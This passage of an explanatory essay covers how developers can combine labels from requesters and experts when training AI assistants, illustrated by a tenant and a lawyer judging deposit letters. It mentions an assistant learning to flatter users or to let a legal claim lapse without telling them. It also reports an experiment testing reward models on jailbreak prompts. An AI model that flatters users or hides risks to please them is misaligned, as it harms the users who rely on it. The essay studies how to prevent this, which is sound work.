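| What could go wrong? | Lawyer | She loses the claim | The threat of a public complaint could backfire |
| What does it leave out? | Lawyer | A formal demand | A chance to settle politely |

Psychologists have found a similar division in how well people know their own personalities. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would judge their own hard-to-observe traits more accurately than others would, and that others would be more accurate about traits that are very desirable or undesirable. In the study, 165 people rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them.

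To find out whether people or their friends were right, Vazire needed a measure that came from neither. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she explains that participants had to give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then watched the recordings for nervous movements. People's own ratings of their anxiety and self-esteem were more accurate than their friends' ratings. Their friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity, and neither did better on talkativeness or assertiveness.

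The friends did better even though their ratings were often more flattering than people's own. The participants they rated highest tended to score highest, while people's self-ratings on such traits had almost no relation to reality, according to an article by Vazire for the Association for Psychological Science. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. She advises trusting people about their mental and emotional lives when others disagree with them.

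Later research broadly supports the division but differs on some traits. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises studies in which others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people were the better judges of their own skill at handling feelings and relationships. For creativity, self-judgments and outside judgments were both often at least somewhat accurate, whereas in Vazire's study friends judged it better than the people themselves.

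These studies are about personality traits rather than letters, so they support the split only by analogy. But they do suggest an exception when the requester has a strong interest in one answer, such as when she asks an assistant whether her novel is any good or whether she was to blame for a quarrel. Her label on usefulness may then be as unreliable as a self-rating of intelligence, so the developer should rely more on outsiders, even though the request is very personal.

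Some evidence from AI training experiments supports keeping the questions separate, as Coyne advises. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels from Anthropic's early experiment, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
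|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model hid a conflict that was obvious in the separate ones, because a harmful answer could score well overall if it was helpful enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on information the model doesn't have. When one of these models judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the harmful answer won only 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

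They point out that a developer who knows which question each label answered could instead train two models and combine their scores deliberately. They didn't test that, and they had no data comparing requesters with experts. The experiment is stronger evidence that pooling labels for different questions does harm than it is for any particular way of dividing the questions.

### Letting each judge learn from the other

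In the small model, either judge would always be right if they also knew what the other knows, so a developer should try to share information between them before choosing between their verdicts. Suppose again that the expert's part of the difference is the larger one. Even a briefing that reveals only half of that part's variance to the requester would raise her accuracy from 64.8% to 78.2%.

To collect briefed labels, the developer could first record the tenant's own choice, then have her read a short note on the deadline, answer a question that checks whether she understood it, and choose again. The lawyer can write one note for thousands of tenants, which takes far less of his time than labelling each pair himself. But if he leaves out a fact or describes one in alarming terms, every tenant who reads the note will err in the same direction, so a second lawyer should check it.

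Briefing the requester works badly if she would need years of training to use the facts, or if she is too upset to take them in. The developer can then tell the expert about her situation instead. Before the lawyer judges the letters, he should know that the tenant needs a reference, how soon she needs it and how much money is at stake. He should also say which letter he thinks she would choose if she understood the law, since otherwise he may choose the one he would send himself.

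Briefing the requester protects her privacy better than sharing her context with an outside expert. Telling the tenant about the deadline exposes nobody, because the deadline is public. Telling a stranger about her housing plans exposes her, and a leak could be dangerous if her partner monitors her phone. A developer should therefore prefer to brief the requester where both methods would work. If an expert needs context, he rarely needs all of it. The lawyer can do his job knowing only that she needs a reference from this landlord within two weeks, without her name, her address or the rest of the conversation. The requester should agree to this and see what he will receive. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the resulting labels could poorly represent people who guard their privacy.

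### Spending money on the right labels

Experts are expensive. Lambert reports that even a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. Buyers also have to book people in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and they throw away much of the early data because it is poor. Requesters' ratings cost very little once a product has users. No developer could have a lawyer read every letter, so developers have to decide which ones a lawyer should read.

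Early research on choosing questions for human judges treated the judges as interchangeable. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) notes that previous work had focused on which questions to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues also let the system decide whom to ask and when. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant research papers. Each day it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor answers at random, one is only slightly better than random, and one is highly reliable.

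The system tracks its estimates about the papers and asks for advice only when the answer could improve its later choices enough to justify the delay. In simulations on 20 such problems, it earned more than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

A less reliable professor can sometimes tell you more than the most reliable one. The most reliable professor picks the better kind of paper nearly every time, whether it is slightly or far better, so his choices don't show how large the difference is. A less reliable professor makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so his error rate indicates its size. For the same reason, a developer can learn something about how much two letters differ in quality from how evenly requesters split between them, even if most requesters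 are careless.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which more accurate infection tests cost more. A strategy that never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average than theirs because it saved the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine. A developer who relies entirely on thumbs-up ratings makes a similar saving. But the method Freedman and colleagues propose assumes that all the judges want the same thing and differ only in how well they can recognise it. It could help decide when to pay a lawyer to check for deadlines, but not whether the tenant's reference is worth more than her deposit.

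A developer can also use a few expensive labels to correct many cheap ones. Suppose 68% of 10,000 tenants prefer the friendlier of two letters. The developer briefs a random sample of 400. Before the briefing, 71% of the sample preferred the friendlier letter, and afterwards 43% do. The corrected estimate for all tenants is

43% + (68% − 71%) = 40%

The bracket allows for the sample having been slightly fonder of friendly letters than tenants in general.

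*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of correction. The correction is right on average, but the paper shows that the small sample of trusted labels limits its precision, however many cheap labels the developer adds. The paper's method gives the trusted labels less weight when the cheap ones seem accurate, and more when the cheap ones seem biased or when there are many trusted labels. This adds a little bias but makes training steadier. In tests on language models with up to about 3 billion parameters, the method did better than earlier ones when trusted labels were scarce.

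The cheap labels in that study came from AI models, so using the method to correct requesters' labels is untested. It would probably correct errors caused by missing facts better than errors caused by flattery, because a tenant who has been told the facts may still enjoy being flattered, and then the supposedly trusted labels would contain the same bias.

### Who sets the weights

If the tenant and the lawyer still disagree after sharing what they know, someone has to decide how much each verdict counts. Briefing a small sample of requesters can help, because it indicates which kind of request the developer is dealing with. In the model, a full briefing changes the requester's verdict 35.2% of the time when the expert's part of the difference is larger, and 14.8% of the time when the requester's part is. The developer should first subtract the changes that would have happened without any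 briefing. If briefings about birthday poems then change hardly any verdicts, the developer can rely on requesters alone for those, but if briefings about deposit letters change a third of the verdicts, unbriefed labels for the letters need correcting.

Comparing whole assistants is a poor way to find out whether the choice of judge matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked six AI models in exactly the same order. The rankings matched in large part because there were so few models; the same disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. A developer who saw only the six-model ranking might wrongly conclude that tenants and lawyers are interchangeable as judges, and then train on thousands of individual labels, where the choice between them does matter.

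A simple weighted sum also allows a charming enough answer to make up for any legal defect. For serious risks, it would be safer to count the requester's rating only if the answer passes the expert's check or at least warns the user. The tenant could still choose to let her claim lapse, but the assistant wouldn't learn to let it lapse without telling her.

The tenant should decide how to balance the money against the reference in her own letter, since both are hers. For people who haven't said what they want, the developer could base the default on a random sample of tenants, provided it briefs them first. It should also publish the weights it uses so that others can object to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences when their labels shape a shared model. The tenant gains nothing by exaggerating when she chooses her own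 letter, but a landlords' association might gain a good deal by rating friendly letters highly.

### The third letter

Suppose the tenant scores each letter from 0 to 10 for how well it suits her plans, and the lawyer uses the same scale for how well it protects her claim. Their answers to the separate questions have shown that neither of the first two letters does both well, so the developer asks for a third. Letter C thanks the landlord for the tenancy, formally demands the deposit by a date within the legal period, and offers to discuss any deductions. It doesn't mention court or a public complaint.

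| Letter | Tenant's score | Lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: friendly, misses the deadline | 9 | 1 |
| B: formal and threatening | 2 | 8 |
| C: formal and polite | 8 | 9 |

With only letters A and B to choose from, A wins if the tenant's score counts for more than half of the total, and B wins if it counts for less. Letter C beats B at any weight, and it beats A unless the tenant's score counts for more than about 89%. The dispute about whose verdict should prevail arose mostly because the first two letters were poor options.

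The lawyer and the tenant can also improve on C together, which neither could do alone. The lawyer knows that the deadline is four weeks away, and the tenant knows that her new landlord wants the reference within two. The tenant can ask for the reference now and still have time to send the formal demand after she receives it.

The developer can now collect more useful labels. The briefed tenant compares C with A, the lawyer who knows about the reference compares C with B, and both choose C. The developer stores the tenant's stated goals with the prompt. C is also a sensible default for tenants who don't mention a reference, because a polite tone does them little harm and the demand protects their claim. The assistant can add a sentence about the deadline and ask whether they need anything else from the landlord. If a tenant replies that she has already sent two polite demands and no longer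 needs anything from him, the reward model can score a sterner letter higher for her.
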